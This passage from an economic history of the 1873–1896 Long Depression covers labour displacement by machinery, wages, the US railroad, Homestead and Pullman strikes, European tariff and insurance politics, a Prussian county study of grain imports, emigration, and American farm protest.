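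Estimates for the 1870s are even less reliable. The blog Conversable Economist, drawing on a 1956 article by Samuel Bernstein, reports estimates of unemployment above 20% and sometimes above 30%, and a 32% fall in production between 1873 and 1878. Bernstein's measure of production included railway revenues, imports and bank clearings, all in money terms, so falling prices exaggerate the drop. The unemployment rates are not based on a proper count, though Pennsylvania's statistics office wrote at the end of the first year that it had probably never seen so many workers, skilled and unskilled, moving from place to place for jobs that did not exist.

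### Why displacement did not become lasting mass unemployment

If output per worker in a trade rises by g% a year and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to buyers, the price also falls by g% a year. With a demand elasticity of ε, sales then rise by about ε × g% a year. Each unit takes g% less labour than the year before, so employment in the trade changes by roughly (ε − 1) × g% a year.

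Suppose the labour needed for each unit falls by 3% a year (g = 3), about the rate in the coal mines and the cotton mill. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow by 1.5% a year, so the trade loses 1.5% of its jobs a year, or about a quarter of them in twenty years. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow by 4.5% a year and the trade gains 1.5% more jobs a year, or about a third more in twenty years. At 7% a year, the rate in the implement factory, the workforce would halve in twenty years with the lower elasticity and double with the higher one.

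Population growth also raises demand. The American population grew by 25% in the 1880s, or 2.2% a year. If each person buys the same amount at a given price, that adds 2.2 points to annual sales growth. A trade with an elasticity of only 0.5 would then still add 0.7% to its workforce each year, so a good deal of displacement can go unnoticed in a growing country.

The formula assumes that the price falls as fast as the need for labour, but labour is only part of the cost of most goods. If wages make up a third of the cost and a machine saves 6% of the labour, the price falls by only 2%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by only 3%, and the trade loses 3% of its jobs. In the late nineteenth century the assumption was more plausible than it sounds, because coal, steel and freight were all getting cheaper at once.

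The Pennsylvania iron furnace in the table allows a rough check. Between the early 1860s and the late 1870s, its output per worker rose by 57% and the price of its iron fell by 32%. Its output rose by nearly half while its workforce fell from 76 to 71. Its total sales in dollars hardly changed, as they would with an elasticity of 1. This does not measure the demand for iron in general, because one furnace can win customers from another.

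Grain was the clearest case of weak demand. Atkinson reckoned that ten people working for a year, from the wheat fields of Dakota to a New York bakery, could supply a thousand people with all the bread they ate. Those people did not want twice as much bread when it became cheaper. Much of the loss fell on farm workers in other countries, who had never seen the machines. In Britain, landlords who could not find tenants turned more than a million acres of arable land into pasture. A thousand acres needed about 25 labourers under crops and about five under grass. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace calculated that the change had pushed 20,000 farm workers off the land, and that most had moved to the towns.

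Demand for steel and rail freight, by contrast, grew rapidly. Americans used 106 pounds of iron per head in 1870 and 283 in 1890, and their use of steel per head tripled in the 1880s. Freight traffic grew so much as rates fell that railways employed more than 750,000 people by 1895, even though each freight train carried about twice as much as in 1873. Lower prices, higher incomes and borrowed money all contributed to this demand.

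Cotton cloth was somewhere in between. Its American price fell from about 17 cents a yard in 1831 to 7 cents in 1880, and consumption per head rose from 5.9 pounds to 13.9. That implies a price elasticity of demand close to 1, or a little below it after allowing for higher incomes. Output per worker rose nearly fourfold, so cloth took about 40% fewer workers per head of population. But the population almost quadrupled, so on these figures the number of mill jobs still more than doubled.

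### New occupations, and who got them

Some displaced workers moved into kinds of work that had not existed before. Wright's Chautauqua textbook lists telegraph and telephone companies, rubber factories, sewing-machine works and electroplating, which made silver-coated tableware affordable for ordinary households. Nickel plating employed more than 30,000 people within about six years of its introduction. Wells added house decoration, stained glass, improved plumbing and heating, and a fancy-button trade that had quadrupled in a decade. He expected people to spend more on comfort and taste as they grew richer, and labour to move from the great staples into these lines of work.

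The totals support Wright. Between 1870 and 1890 the American population grew by 62% and the number of people with an occupation by 82%. *The Depression of 1893*, an economic history article, puts industrial employment in 1890 at nearly 4.75 million. Wright also compared 1860 with 1890 and found a far larger rise in the number of people with an occupation, but the 1860 census did not record the occupations of enslaved people, so that comparison exaggerates the growth. By 1895 he had become more optimistic about machinery and wrote that his earlier conclusions had rested on limited experience.

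The new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones. In 1886 the American consul in Chemnitz, a textile town in Saxony, described handloom weavers who had worked as independent masters and given work to others. As power looms took over the plainer cloth, they had to look for factory jobs. When their eyesight failed, the factories replaced them with younger workers. Yet reports from the same town said that most people lived better than ever before. Both accounts can be true because the weavers were a small part of the population.

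Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, reach a similar judgement about the last two centuries. New technology has created more jobs than it has destroyed, but some workers became unemployed or saw their skills lose value, and the damage may have lasted into the next generation. They think the period from 1750 to 1850, when textile machines replaced hand spinners and weavers, may be a closer match for labour-replacing AI than anything later. Wells described the 50,000 English stocking knitters and their families who lost their living to machines early in the nineteenth century, most of whom took about forty years to escape from hunger and misery. He still thought the change worthwhile, since the hosiery trade later employed far more people at better pay. Wright admitted that for the displaced man "no philosophical, economic, or ethical answer is sufficient".

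### Money wages and real wages

American money wages were only slightly lower in 1896 than in 1873 in Bry's series, but they had fallen steeply and recovered in between. Real wages were almost the same in 1879 as in 1873, while the Minneapolis Fed's price index dropped from 36 to 28, so money wages must have fallen by nearly a quarter in those six years. They then rose by about the same proportion up to 1896. This estimate mixes two sources and may be several points out, but it shows fairly clearly that employers cut pay heavily in the 1870s and that workers won most of it back over the next seventeen years, in dollars that bought more.

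This also rules out a claim that Conversable Economist repeats, that real wages fell by half in the depression of the 1870s. Bry's figures show no loss over the six years for workers in steady jobs. Workers paid in company scrip, which only the company's shop accepted, may have lost a great deal, as did anyone who worked three days a week.

Employers could usually cut wages by about 10% at a time in a slump, and sometimes did so twice, but it was harder to keep the cuts in place when trade improved. *Bradstreet's* found that pay in 1885–87 was 10–15% higher than in 1882–85 in woollen mills and clothing, 15% higher in cotton, silk and iron mills, and 20% higher in the anthracite mines. Shop prices barely changed in these years, so most of the increase was real.

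Machines often raised the pay of the people who worked them. On the Illinois Central Railroad, the cost of running a locomotive one mile fell from 26.5 cents in 1857 to 13.9 cents in 1886, but the part paid to drivers and firemen rose from 4.5 cents (17%) to 5.5 cents (40%). In a Rhode Island cotton mill, a worker in 1840 made 9,600 yards of cloth a year for $176, working thirteen or fourteen hours a day. In 1886 a worker in the same mill made about 30,000 yards in ten-hour days and earned $285. Output had tripled, while pay had risen by 62%. Wright generally praised the factory system, but he concluded that wage earners had not received a fair share of the gains from machinery compared with the owners of capital.

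### The railroad strikes of 1877

The first national strike began in July 1877 on the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad at Martinsburg, West Virginia, after the company cut all wages by 10%. The men had other complaints. Many had work only three or four days a week and had to spend two or three days a week away from home at their own expense, often paying a dollar a day for a bed and meals at the company's hotel. The company sometimes held back their monthly pay for two to four months. Part of the state militia sided with the strikers and refused to fire on them, and federal troops then cleared the line.

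The 1877 railroad strike in Pittsburgh was partly about saving labour. The Pennsylvania Railroad had cut wages by 10% after the crash of 1873 and by another 10% in June 1877. In July it ordered freight trains on one section to run as "double-headers", with 34 cars and two engines, which let it do without half of the conductors, brakemen and flagmen there. Heavier trains made freight cheaper, but the men whose jobs were being cut refused to take a double-header out.

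About twenty-five men stopped the first trains on 19 July. By the next day, four or five thousand people had gathered near the station. State troops fired into the crowd, and coroners held inquests on 22 people, most of whom the soldiers had killed. The crowd then burned about 1,600 railway cars, 126 locomotives and nearly all the company's buildings in that part of the city. The courts held the county liable for the damage, and it eventually paid about $2.8 million. Strikes and riots spread to Chicago, St. Louis and several other cities, but the strikers did not win back their wages.

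### The strikes of 1885 and 1886

In March 1885 nearly 4,000 shopmen on the southwestern railways of the financier Jay Gould struck against cuts that had taken 10–15% off their pay since the previous September. Freight traffic in Missouri, Kansas and Texas almost stopped. Most of the public took the strikers' side because the railways had cut wages when business had not fallen. Within ten days the governors of Missouri and Kansas helped arrange a settlement that restored the old wages and promised thirty days' notice of any change.

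The workers lost a second strike a year later. It began when a Texas line dismissed a foreman prominent in the Knights of Labor, a national workers' organisation, and about 10,000 men walked out. The company refused to negotiate with the Knights and hired replacements, and this time the public had little sympathy for the strikers.

The Gould dispute was a small part of the unrest that year. Strikes affected 2,284 establishments in 1885 and 9,861 in 1886, and the 1886 figure was 44% of the total for 1881–1886. Unions had chosen 1 May 1886 to begin a national campaign for the eight-hour day. On 4 May, someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a labour rally at Haymarket Square in Chicago. The explosion and the shooting that followed killed seven officers and at least four other people.

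Wright's Bureau counted 3,902 strikes from 1881 to 1886, involving 1.3 million workers. About 47% succeeded, 13% partly succeeded and 40% failed. Strikers lost $52 million in wages, or about $39 each.

### Homestead, 1892, and Pullman, 1894

At the Carnegie steelworks in Homestead, near Pittsburgh, skilled workers' pay rose and fell with the market price of steel, but could not drop below a set minimum. In 1892 the company wanted to lower that minimum. The proposal affected only a small part of the workforce, but the company also refused to deal with the union, the Amalgamated Association of Iron and Steel Workers. It closed the works on 30 June and prepared to reopen them with non-union labour. The rest of the employees, about 3,000 of whom did not belong to the union, joined the dispute.

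Early in July the company sent armed guards from the Pinkerton detective agency up the river in two barges. Strikers behind steel barricades fired on them, used a small cannon and tried to burn the boats with oil until the guards surrendered. By Wright's account, seven guards and eleven workers or spectators died, though later histories usually give a total nearer ten. The governor sent the state's entire militia, the company reopened the works with new men, and the union gave up in November.

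The Pullman company built and operated railway sleeping cars from a company town outside Chicago. Orders fell sharply in the slump that followed the crash of 1893, and the company cut wages by about a quarter without lowering the rents on the houses it let to its workers. Like indebted farmers paying mortgage interest, these families owed fixed payments out of a falling income.

The Pullman workers struck in May 1894. The American Railway Union, which claimed about 150,000 members, refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, and the 24 railways serving Chicago united against the union. Wright, who chaired the federal commission on the strike, put the lost wages in his textbook at about $350,000 for 3,100 Pullman employees and $1.4 million for some 100,000 railway workers, while the railways lost nearly $5 million in earnings. *Bradstreet's* estimated the national cost at $80 million. Police,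 militia, marshals and federal soldiers in Chicago numbered 14,186, and the commission counted twelve people shot dead. Officially, the federal soldiers were there to protect the mails and enforce court orders. The strike collapsed in July.

### What the strikes followed

The table lists the disputes alongside prices, wages and the state of trade. Prices come from the Minneapolis Fed's index, and the dates of slumps and recoveries come from the NBER.

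| | Living costs beforehand | Money wages | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1877 | down 11% since 1873 | two cuts of 10% on the Pennsylvania | slump after a crash |
| Gould railroads, 1885 | flat | cuts of 10–15% | end of a slump |
| Strike wave, 1886 | flat | rising in many trades | recovery |
| Homestead, 1892 | flat since 1884 | proposed cut for some workers | expansion |
| Pullman, 1894 | slightly down | cut of about a quarter | slump after a crash |

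The unrest did not closely follow the fall in living costs. The cost-of-living index was flat between 1884 and 1893, years that included the strike wave of 1886 and the battle at Homestead. In 1877, after prices had fallen steeply, railwaymen complained that their pay had fallen further. A man whose wage was cut by 10% twice kept 81% of it. With living costs down 11%, he could buy about 9% less than in 1873, even with a full week's work.

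Cuts in money wages explain more of the strikes. They set off the disputes of 1877, 1885 and 1894. A proposed cut also began the Homestead dispute, although the future of the union soon mattered more. Financial crises seem to have caused strikes mainly by leading to wage cuts. After the crashes of 1873 and 1893, employers lost orders and credit and reduced pay. Strikes followed four years after the first crash and one year after the second.

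This explanation does not fit 1886. Trade was improving and many employers were raising wages, yet more establishments had strikes than in the previous three years combined. Workers were asking for more money and shorter hours because employers needed them again. In each year of the 1882–85 slump, strikes had affected fewer establishments than in 1880. Workers had more reasons to strike in hard times but less chance of winning, and, as Bemis complained, the unions lost many of their members. Five cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest looking for two kinds of unrest, one over pay cuts in bad years and another over a larger share in good ones.

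Machines were rarely the stated cause of strikes. More than 77% of the strikes between 1881 and 1886 were for higher wages, shorter hours or both, or against wage cuts. Among the famous disputes, the main exception was the one over double-headers at Pittsburgh. Part of the reason is that a strike works only for people whose employer still needs them. The Chemnitz master weaver had no employer to strike against, and the English farm labourer whose field had become pasture had already lost his job. They could look for work in a town, emigrate, or ask the government for help.

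## Politics in Europe, 1876–1896: tariffs, social insurance and emigration

By the late 1870s grain growers across Western Europe were selling into the same falling market, but their countries responded differently. Germany and France taxed imported grain. Britain let its wheat acreage shrink, while Danish farmers fed cheap grain to cows and pigs. Ireland had no government of its own, and its tenant farmers organised against their landlords.

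| | Imported grain | Other government measures | Farming by the 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | taxed from 1879, more heavily from 1885 | ban on socialist organisations, insurance for workers | estates still grew grain, but many labourers left |
| France | taxed, heavily from 1885 | general tariff of 1892 | a large rural population stayed on the land |
| Britain | free | elected county councils | much arable land became pasture |
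| Denmark | free | loans and help for co-operatives | butter and bacon for export |
| Ireland | free, under British law | rent courts, loans to buy farms | tenants began to buy their land |

### Germany: the tariff, the ban on socialists and the insurance laws

Until the mid-1870s the landed nobility of eastern Prussia, the Junkers, supported free trade because they had exported grain for generations and did not want to pay more for iron. Gourevitch (1977), in *International Trade, Domestic Coalitions, and Liberty*, dates their change of mind to the sharp drop in wheat prices that began in 1875. Heavy industry had turned against free trade a little earlier. Steel producers formed their own association in 1874, and by 1876 most chambers of commerce opposed it as well.

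Chancellor Otto von Bismarck brought ironmasters and Junkers together in the tariff of 1879. Gourevitch worked out what each economic group stood to gain from every combination of high and low duties, and found that none of them preferred the actual result, which was high duties on both food and industrial goods. Ironmasters preferred cheap bread because it kept wages down, and Junkers preferred cheap iron. Each accepted the other's duty in exchange for its own. The government got revenue, and Catholics got a truce after Bismarck had fought their church for most of the decade.

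The first duty on grain was 1 mark per 100 kilograms, about a twentieth of the price of wheat. Parliament raised it to 3 marks in 1885 and to 5 in 1887, about a third of the London price.

Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting (2021), in *Trade Shocks, Labor Markets and Elections in the First Globalization*, doubt that grain prices caused the tariff vote of 1879. Two attempts to assassinate the emperor had dominated the election campaign of 1878. Rural eastern Prussia and the Conservative Party were not overrepresented among the 204 members of parliament who backed protection early. Catholic members from constituencies around the growing cities led the push. The influence of the Junkers is easier to see in the tariff increases of 1885 and 1887.

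The assassination attempts also gave Bismarck a majority for the Anti-Socialist Law of October 1878. Until 1890, it let the police close socialist associations, meetings and newspapers, though socialists could still stand for parliament. Meanwhile Bismarck tried to win workers over with insurance. A law of 1883 provided sick pay and medical care, with workers paying two-thirds of the contributions. A law of 1884 made employers pay for industrial accidents, and a law of 1889 created pensions for disabled workers and for those who reached seventy. None of these laws insured workers against losing their jobs to a machine or a slump, and Germany had no national unemployment insurance until 1927.

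Bismarck's policy failed to weaken the socialists as he had intended. They won 437,000 votes in 1878 and 1.43 million in 1890, rising from under 8% of the vote to almost 20%. The party might have grown even faster without the laws, so Kersting (2022), in *The political economy of social identity in 19th century Germany*, compared places. Some towns and industries had insurance funds before Bismarck's scheme, so the new laws changed less there. After allowing for the share of blue-collar workers, Kersting found no sign that either the insurance or the bans had cut the socialist vote. The party smuggled in an illegal newspaper, which it used to criticise the weaknesses of the insurance, demand more and claim credit for what workers had received. It also used mutual health funds, which were legal, as cover for political organisation.

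### The Agrarian League and the antisemitic parties

Bismarck's successor, Georg von Caprivi, who governed from 1890 to 1894, signed treaties that lowered the grain duty to 3.5 marks in exchange for better access to foreign markets for German manufactures. Landowners responded in February 1893 by founding the Agrarian League, which soon had well over 150,000 members, most of them small farmers. The League backed parliamentary candidates who promised to defend agriculture.

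Small farmers had less to gain from grain duties than the Junkers did, because many of them sold meat and milk and bought feed. The League told them that all farmers had the same interest, and Gourevitch notes that Junker-led movements mixed this appeal with antisemitism and distrust of cities. The historian Robert Gellately uses the term "political antisemitism" for the organised movements that appeared in Europe in the last third of the century, at about the same time as the word "antisemitism". Supporters presented the struggle against Jews as secular. In Hesse, Otto Böckel built a following among indebted peasants by blaming Jewish cattle dealers and moneylenders.

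The antisemitic parties won 16 of the 397 seats in the national parliament in 1893, with 3.4% of the vote. Their influence on larger organisations probably mattered more. The Conservative Party had put an attack on Jewish influence into its programme in December 1892, partly to avoid losing voters to the antisemitic parties.

### France and Britain

France raised its tariffs in stages. A law of 1881 protected industry more than farming, and in the same year the government barred American meat as unhealthy. Sugar growers got help in 1884, and duties on grain and meat followed in 1885 and 1887. The Méline tariff of 1892, named after the politician Jules Méline, covered both industry and agriculture. Royalists and republicans, Catholics and their opponents all voted for it.

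In France, members of parliament had to work out the bargain among themselves, without a Bismarck to arrange it. This may explain why a tariff covering both farming and industry came thirteen years later than in Germany. Gourevitch thinks the tariff strengthened the Republic, because conservatives discovered that a republic could protect their property. France, a democracy, thus adopted nearly the same trade policy as Germany, a semi-authoritarian monarchy.

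Britain kept free trade, and its wheat area fell from about 3.6 million acres in 1874 to 1.4 million in 1895. The Fair Trade League campaigned for duties within an imperial system, and steelmakers wanted protection, as they did everywhere, but most manufacturers did not join them. They could still sell to the empire, and bankers and shipowners earned their living from open trade.

The weak resistance of British landowners, who had wealth and many friends in Parliament, is harder to explain. Many drew income from mines, city property and shares as well as from rents. Others had already switched from grain to milk and meat, and needed prosperous customers in the towns. Voters also remembered the campaign that had ended the old duties on imported grain in 1846, and they associated protection with expensive bread and aristocratic privilege. Landowners then lost political ground in 1888, when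 elected county councils took over local government from magistrates, who were mostly landowners.

### Denmark: butter and bacon

Danish farmers faced the same grain prices as the Junkers, but dairy farmers buy grain as well as grow it. Cheaper feed made butter and bacon more profitable, and Britain's growing towns bought both. Denmark also had many medium-sized family farms, which suited dairying because owners do its careful daily work better than gangs of hired labourers on a large estate.

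Small farms could not afford the new steam-powered machines that separated cream from milk. In 1882 farmers in western Jutland set up a co-operative dairy, and by 1900 Denmark had about a thousand. Members sent their milk to a shared plant and divided the profit in proportion to what they had delivered. When Germany banned imports of live Danish pigs in 1887, farmers opened the first co-operative bacon factory and sold bacon to Britain instead. The state provided loans and technical advice.

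Danish politics was less peaceful than this suggests. From 1885 to 1894 the Conservative prime minister, J. B. S. Estrup, raised and spent money under provisional budgets that the elected lower house had refused to pass. The dispute was over parliament's powers and the cost of fortifying Copenhagen, so it is poor evidence of how cheap grain affects politics. In 1891, however, the government and its moderate opponents agreed to support poor people over sixty from taxes, without requiring contributions from them.

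### Ireland: the Land War

Irish tenants faced a similar problem to the farmer with a mortgage, since rent was a fixed sum of money. A tenant who sells £60 of butter and cattle a year and pays £20 in rent keeps £40. If prices drop by a quarter, the same goods bring in £45 and he keeps £25. His income has fallen by more than a third, while his landlord's has not changed.

Bad harvests between 1877 and 1879 made things worse, and many families in the west faced hunger. In October 1879 the former political prisoner Michael Davitt and the member of parliament Charles Stewart Parnell founded the Irish National Land League. It urged tenants to refuse unfair rents and to shun anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. In 1880 the people of one district in County Mayo refused to work for, serve or speak to a land agent, Captain Charles Boycott, whose name became the word for the tactic. Volunteers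 from the north harvested his crops under the guard of about a thousand soldiers and police. There was also violence, and the rural offences connected with land that police recorded rose from about 860 in 1879 to more than 4,400 in 1881.

The British government used both force and concessions. It took powers to hold suspects without trial and jailed Parnell for six months. William Gladstone's Land Act of 1881 gave tenants secure possession as long as they paid their rent, let them sell their interest in the farm, and set up courts that could fix a fair rent for fifteen years. The courts cut rents by about a fifth on average, which would bring the income of the tenant in the example back up from £25 to £29.

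The law had already shifted part of the loss from tenants to landlords. From 1885 Conservative governments also lent Irish tenants the money to buy their farms, and after a much larger scheme in 1903 most Irish farmers became owners. This settled the dispute over rent, but not the one over who should govern Ireland. Parnell's party won 86 seats in 1885, and Gladstone's bill for Irish self-government split the Liberal Party the following year.

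### Explanations from economic interests

Gourevitch considers economic interests, political institutions, foreign policy and economic ideas as possible explanations for tariffs. He favours economic interests, with institutions playing a smaller part. He argues that the winners everywhere were producers whose gains were large and urgent and who were few enough to organise easily. Consumers would each have saved a little on bread without tariffs, and they had trouble acting together. France reached a similar tariff without Bismarck or the Prussian voting system, which look decisive if one studies only Germany.

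"Those who wanted their goals the most, won", Gourevitch writes, but it is too easy to judge how much a group wanted something by whether it won. He admits that British and German farmers could each have had good economic reasons for choosing the other's policy. His argument is strongest when it relies on facts that one can check in advance, such as farm size, landowners' other income and what farmers sold. These explain much of the difference between Denmark and eastern Prussia.

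Rogowski (1987), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Trade*, starts from a theorem that Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson proved in 1941. More trade harms the owners of resources that are scarce in a country compared with the rest of the world, and benefits the owners of those that are abundant. Land was scarce in Germany and abundant in America, so importing American wheat lowered the rent that German land could earn. Rogowski assumes that those who gain from more trade will try to continue the change and those who lose will try to stop it. Cheaper freight has the same effect as a tariff cut, so railways and steamships could set these groups against each other before any government had acted.

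Ronald Rogowski divides economies by their supplies of land, labour and capital. Germany had plenty of labour but was short of land and capital, so landowners and capitalists should both have wanted protection, while workers should have wanted free trade. This fits the alliance of 1879 and the socialists' opposition to taxes on bread. It also explains why small farmers sided with the Junkers, since both groups used land. Britain had plenty of capital and labour, so its towns should have united against the countryside, and they broadly did.

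The other countries fit Rogowski's model less well. He groups northern France with Britain, but French manufacturers and farmers voted for protection together. Danish farmers used scarce land as intensively as anyone in Europe, but did not need a tariff. The model does not distinguish between land used to grow wheat for sale and land used to keep cows that eat imported grain. In Ireland the conflict was between landowners and the people who farmed the land, whom the model puts on the same side. Rogowski says he can predict only the division, and that institutions and culture decide who wins.

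*Class Versus Industry Cleavages* (2003) links political divisions over trade to how easily workers and capital can move between industries. Where they move easily, trade affects all workers alike and all capitalists alike, and politics tends to divide by class. Where they are stuck, a steelworker and his employer may want the same tariff. A Prussian farm labourer could take a factory job in Berlin, but his employer could not move the estate.

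### Rosenberg on depression and illiberal politics

Hans Rosenberg's *Grosse Depression und Bismarckzeit* (1967) gives the depression itself a larger role. Rosenberg argued that long swings in the economy changed people's attitudes, which in turn led political parties to regroup. In his account, years of falling prices and profits discredited the free market and the liberals who had championed it. Landowners, manufacturers and workers organised as rival interests and looked to the state for help, and Jews became scapegoats for financial failures.

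The timing in the 1870s supports him. The German liberals lost their dominance within a few years of the crash, and organised antisemitism followed. The argument is also plausible for Austria. *The machine-building industry and Austria's great depression after 1873* (Schulze, 1997) found that machinery output and investment there support the idea of a real depression, as capital flowed from Austria to Hungary. Antisemitic politics had its greatest success of the period in Vienna, where Karl Lueger's Christian Social Party won control of the city in 1895.

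German industrial output more than doubled between 1873 and 1896 in Bry's figures, so the depression there mostly affected prices and profits. Prices also fell in Britain and Denmark, but neither country produced a sizable antisemitic party. The German parties did not lose their support when prices began to rise after 1896. The socialists went on to win more than a third of the vote in 1912, and antisemitic parties kept their small share. Eley, in *Hans Rosenberg and the Great Depression of 1873–96*, criticizes how Rosenberg linked business cycles to politics.

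Rosenberg did not attribute politics to prices alone. Hagen (1991) points out in *Descent of the Sonderweg* that all of Rosenberg's mature work dealt in some way with the Prussian state and its "political aristocracy". On this reading, falling prices gave the Junkers a reason to fight, and their positions in the army, the civil service and the court gave them the means. This is close to Gourevitch's view, and it does not settle whether ordinary people in the worst-hit districts turned against liberal politics.

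### The study of Prussian counties

Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting (2021) tested this with records from 449 Prussian counties, and the figures below come from that version. The published version, Bräuer and Kersting's *Trade Shocks, Labour Markets and Migration in the First Globalisation* (2024), reaches the same main conclusions.

Prussian farm censuses recorded how much land each county gave to 47 crops. The economists matched these to yearly trade figures for grain, fodder, oil plants and other goods from the United States and Argentina. For each crop they took the rise in Germany's net imports, divided it by the total area under that crop, and multiplied the result by the county's own area. They then added up the crops and divided by the number of workers in the county:

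exposure = sum over crops of (rise in national net imports ÷ national crop area × county crop area) ÷ county workers

If Germany's wheat imports rise by 40 million marks and it has 2 million hectares of wheat, the increase is 20 marks per hectare. A county with 5,000 hectares of wheat and 10,000 workers would have an exposure of 10 marks per worker. A neighbouring county that grows potatoes would have an exposure close to zero, even if it had as many farm workers. Comparing such neighbours helps separate the effect of imports from the general decline of farming.

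A bad German harvest could both raise imports and hurt farmers, making imports look more harmful than they were. To avoid this, the economists used Italy's imports from the same two countries to predict Germany's. Italy was also industrialising and bought on the same world market, but did not share Germany's harvests. The economists kept only the part of each county's exposure that the Italian figures predicted.

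Exposure averaged 19.55 marks per worker between 1895 and 1910, about 3% of a yearly wage. The table shows the estimated effect of an extra 15 marks, or one standard deviation (a county's typical distance from the average). The 95% margins of error are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of 15 marks more exposure | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth, points per year | −0.5 | ±0.15 |
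| Net migration, points per year | −0.2 | ±0.1 |
| Total income growth, points per year | −0.3 | ±0.15 |
| Growth of income per head, points per year | −0.05 | ±0.06 |
| Change in Conservative vote share, points | −0.3 | ±2.4 |
| Change in radical nationalist vote share, points | −0.4 | ±1.9 |

Employment in the average county grew by about 2% a year, so the loss was large. The study's text gives a migration effect of only about 0.1 points, but its coefficients imply closer to 0.2. Over the fifteen years, the most exposed quarter of counties lost about 14% of their population to migration, though they still grew slightly because births outnumbered deaths. The least exposed quarter gained about 5% from migration.

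Total income fell in exposed counties, but income per head hardly changed. In a county with 10,000 workers, for example, cheap wheat might remove the work of 1,000. If nobody leaves, wages fall or 1,000 people are idle. If 1,000 leave for Berlin, total income is a tenth lower, and those who remain earn about as much as before. Day labourers' wages and death rates did not get worse in exposed counties either.

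People could leave because the cities were booming and factories hired workers with little training. By 1907 more than a third of the workforce in Brandenburg, the province around Berlin, had come from other provinces, and about three-quarters of these migrants had low-skilled jobs. In machine-building and chemicals, which were winning export markets, about a quarter of the workers came from another province. Bräuer and colleagues estimate that the migration response to import competition was about four times as strong as in American counties in recent decades.

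In *Labour Mobility Mitigating Trade Shocks*, a short summary of the published study, Bräuer and Kersting add that migrants went to cities where people from their home counties had already settled. They also report that farmers in exposed counties moved towards livestock, a partial version of the Danish solution. The 2021 version had found no change in how much land farmers gave to wheat and fodder.

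### What a comparison of counties can miss

The income estimates are precise, but the vote estimates are less so. The study rules out a large swing to the right in exposed areas, but it cannot rule out that heavy exposure raised the Conservative vote by two points. A gain of one or two points for the radical nationalists in the worst-hit constituencies would have been important, since the antisemitic parties won only 3.4% nationally in 1893.

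The period studied also limits what the results can show about the Long Depression. Average exposure between 1880 and 1895 was only 0.62 marks per worker, so nearly all of the measured shock came later, when prices were rising and factories were hiring. To cover the earlier years, the economists repeated the test with crop prices instead of imports. They again found that people moved away, with no clear effect on votes, but the vote estimates for the 1870s are too imprecise to distinguish a large effect from none.

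A comparison between counties also misses any effect they all shared. If cheap grain had made every constituency in Prussia four points more protectionist, the measured effect would be zero. The Agrarian League worked on a national scale, putting pressure on parties and candidates and recruiting farmers whose own crops faced little American competition. The exposure measure also counts only the United States and Argentina, but the estates' main crop was rye, which Germany bought mostly from Russia.

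The tariff may also help explain the absence of a backlash. By 1895 German grain growers had had sixteen years of protection, so the study shows how voters reacted to cheap imports after landowners had already won much of what they wanted. It also records votes where people lived after some of them had moved, so a labourer who left a Pomeranian estate and voted socialist in Berlin does not appear as a political effect in his old county.

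So the study is strong evidence against the claim that economic ruin drove country people to the radical right. It provides much less evidence on whether well-organised landowners used the fall in prices to win national policies that suited them.

### Emigration

Rogowski cites just under 2 million Germans who emigrated beyond Europe between 1871 and 1890, and 5.1 million people from the United Kingdom, which then included Ireland. On average, about 2 in every thousand people left Germany each year, and about 7 in every thousand left the United Kingdom. These figures count all departures, including those of people who later returned. About 770,000 people left Ireland in the 1880s, and its population fell from 5.4 million in 1871 to 4.7 million in 1891.

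Emigration helped those who stayed, because fewer workers competed for the remaining jobs and farms and emigrants sent money home. It also removed young men without land or work who might have joined protests. France and Britain fit this reading. Few French people emigrated, and France protected its farmers more and more, while Britain had far more emigration and did not protect its farmers at all. The comparison proves little because it covers so few countries, and Britain also had an empire and a long attachment to cheap bread.

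Ireland had both the most emigration and the most rural unrest, so emigration did not guarantee calm. People who had left could still take part in politics at home, and they had better wages with which to support it. Irish emigrants in the United States paid for much of the Land League's work, and Parnell toured American cities in early 1880 to raise money.

Migration also hurt landowners, who could not move their property. In the 1890s Junkers complained that they could not find enough labourers, and brought in Polish seasonal workers from Russia and Austria. A labourer who left an estate for Berlin could earn as much as before or more, while the owner faced lower grain prices and had fewer workers. These losses help to explain why Germany's loudest farm lobby grew up in a period when, by the county figures, people in the exposed districts were no poorer on average.

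## Politics in the United States, 1873–1896: farmers, silver and the railroads

American farmers grew much of the wheat that reduced the incomes of Prussian and English landowners. Many of these farmers spent a quarter of a century organising against railways, banks and the gold standard, and in 1896 the presidential candidate they backed won almost 47% of the vote. Their opposition to the railways does not fit the trade theory that Rogowski applied to Europe. By that theory, American landowners should have gained from cheaper freight and welcomed the railways, because land was plentiful in the United States.

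### The Grange, greenbacks and silver

Employees of the Department of Agriculture founded the Grange in 1867 to relieve the isolation of farm families. After the crash of 1873 it became a protest movement, with 20,000 chapters and 1.5 million members according to the University of Groningen's *Agrarian Distress and the Rise of Populism*.

Its members complained most about freight rates over short distances. Several railways competed for grain between Chicago and New York, but many country towns had only one line. *Populists at the Polls* (Eichengreen, Haines and colleagues, 2017) cites the historian John Hicks, who wrote that a western local rate was sometimes four times the eastern charge for the same distance. Railways also gave large shippers rebates that a single farm could never earn. The companies replied, correctly, that long, full trains cost less per bushel, but farmers served by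 only one line still had no other railway to use.

In the 1870s several Midwestern legislatures capped what railroads and grain warehouses could charge. A Chicago warehouse firm challenged the Illinois law, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court held that a state could regulate a private business in which the public had an interest. Stewart, in *The Economics of American Farm Unrest, 1865-1900*, considers these laws a turning point, because government had until then been regulating business less and less.

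The Greenback Party, which also drew on farmers, blamed the shortage of money. During the Civil War the government had printed paper dollars, or greenbacks, that holders could not exchange for gold. Congress voted in 1875 to make them exchangeable from 1879, which meant keeping them scarce enough to be worth their face value. Debtors wanted more greenbacks, and in 1878 Congress made a partial concession by stopping the Treasury from withdrawing them, but it kept the promise to exchange them for gold.

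Campaigners for a larger money supply then turned to silver. Before the war anyone could bring silver or gold to the mint and have it coined, at a ratio of 16 ounces of silver to one of gold. In 1873 Congress left the ordinary silver dollar out of a new coinage law. Few people noticed, because silver was worth slightly more as metal than as coin. New mines soon pushed its price down, and silver's supporters began to call the law the "Crime of '73". By 1896 the silver in a dollar was worth just over 50 cents.

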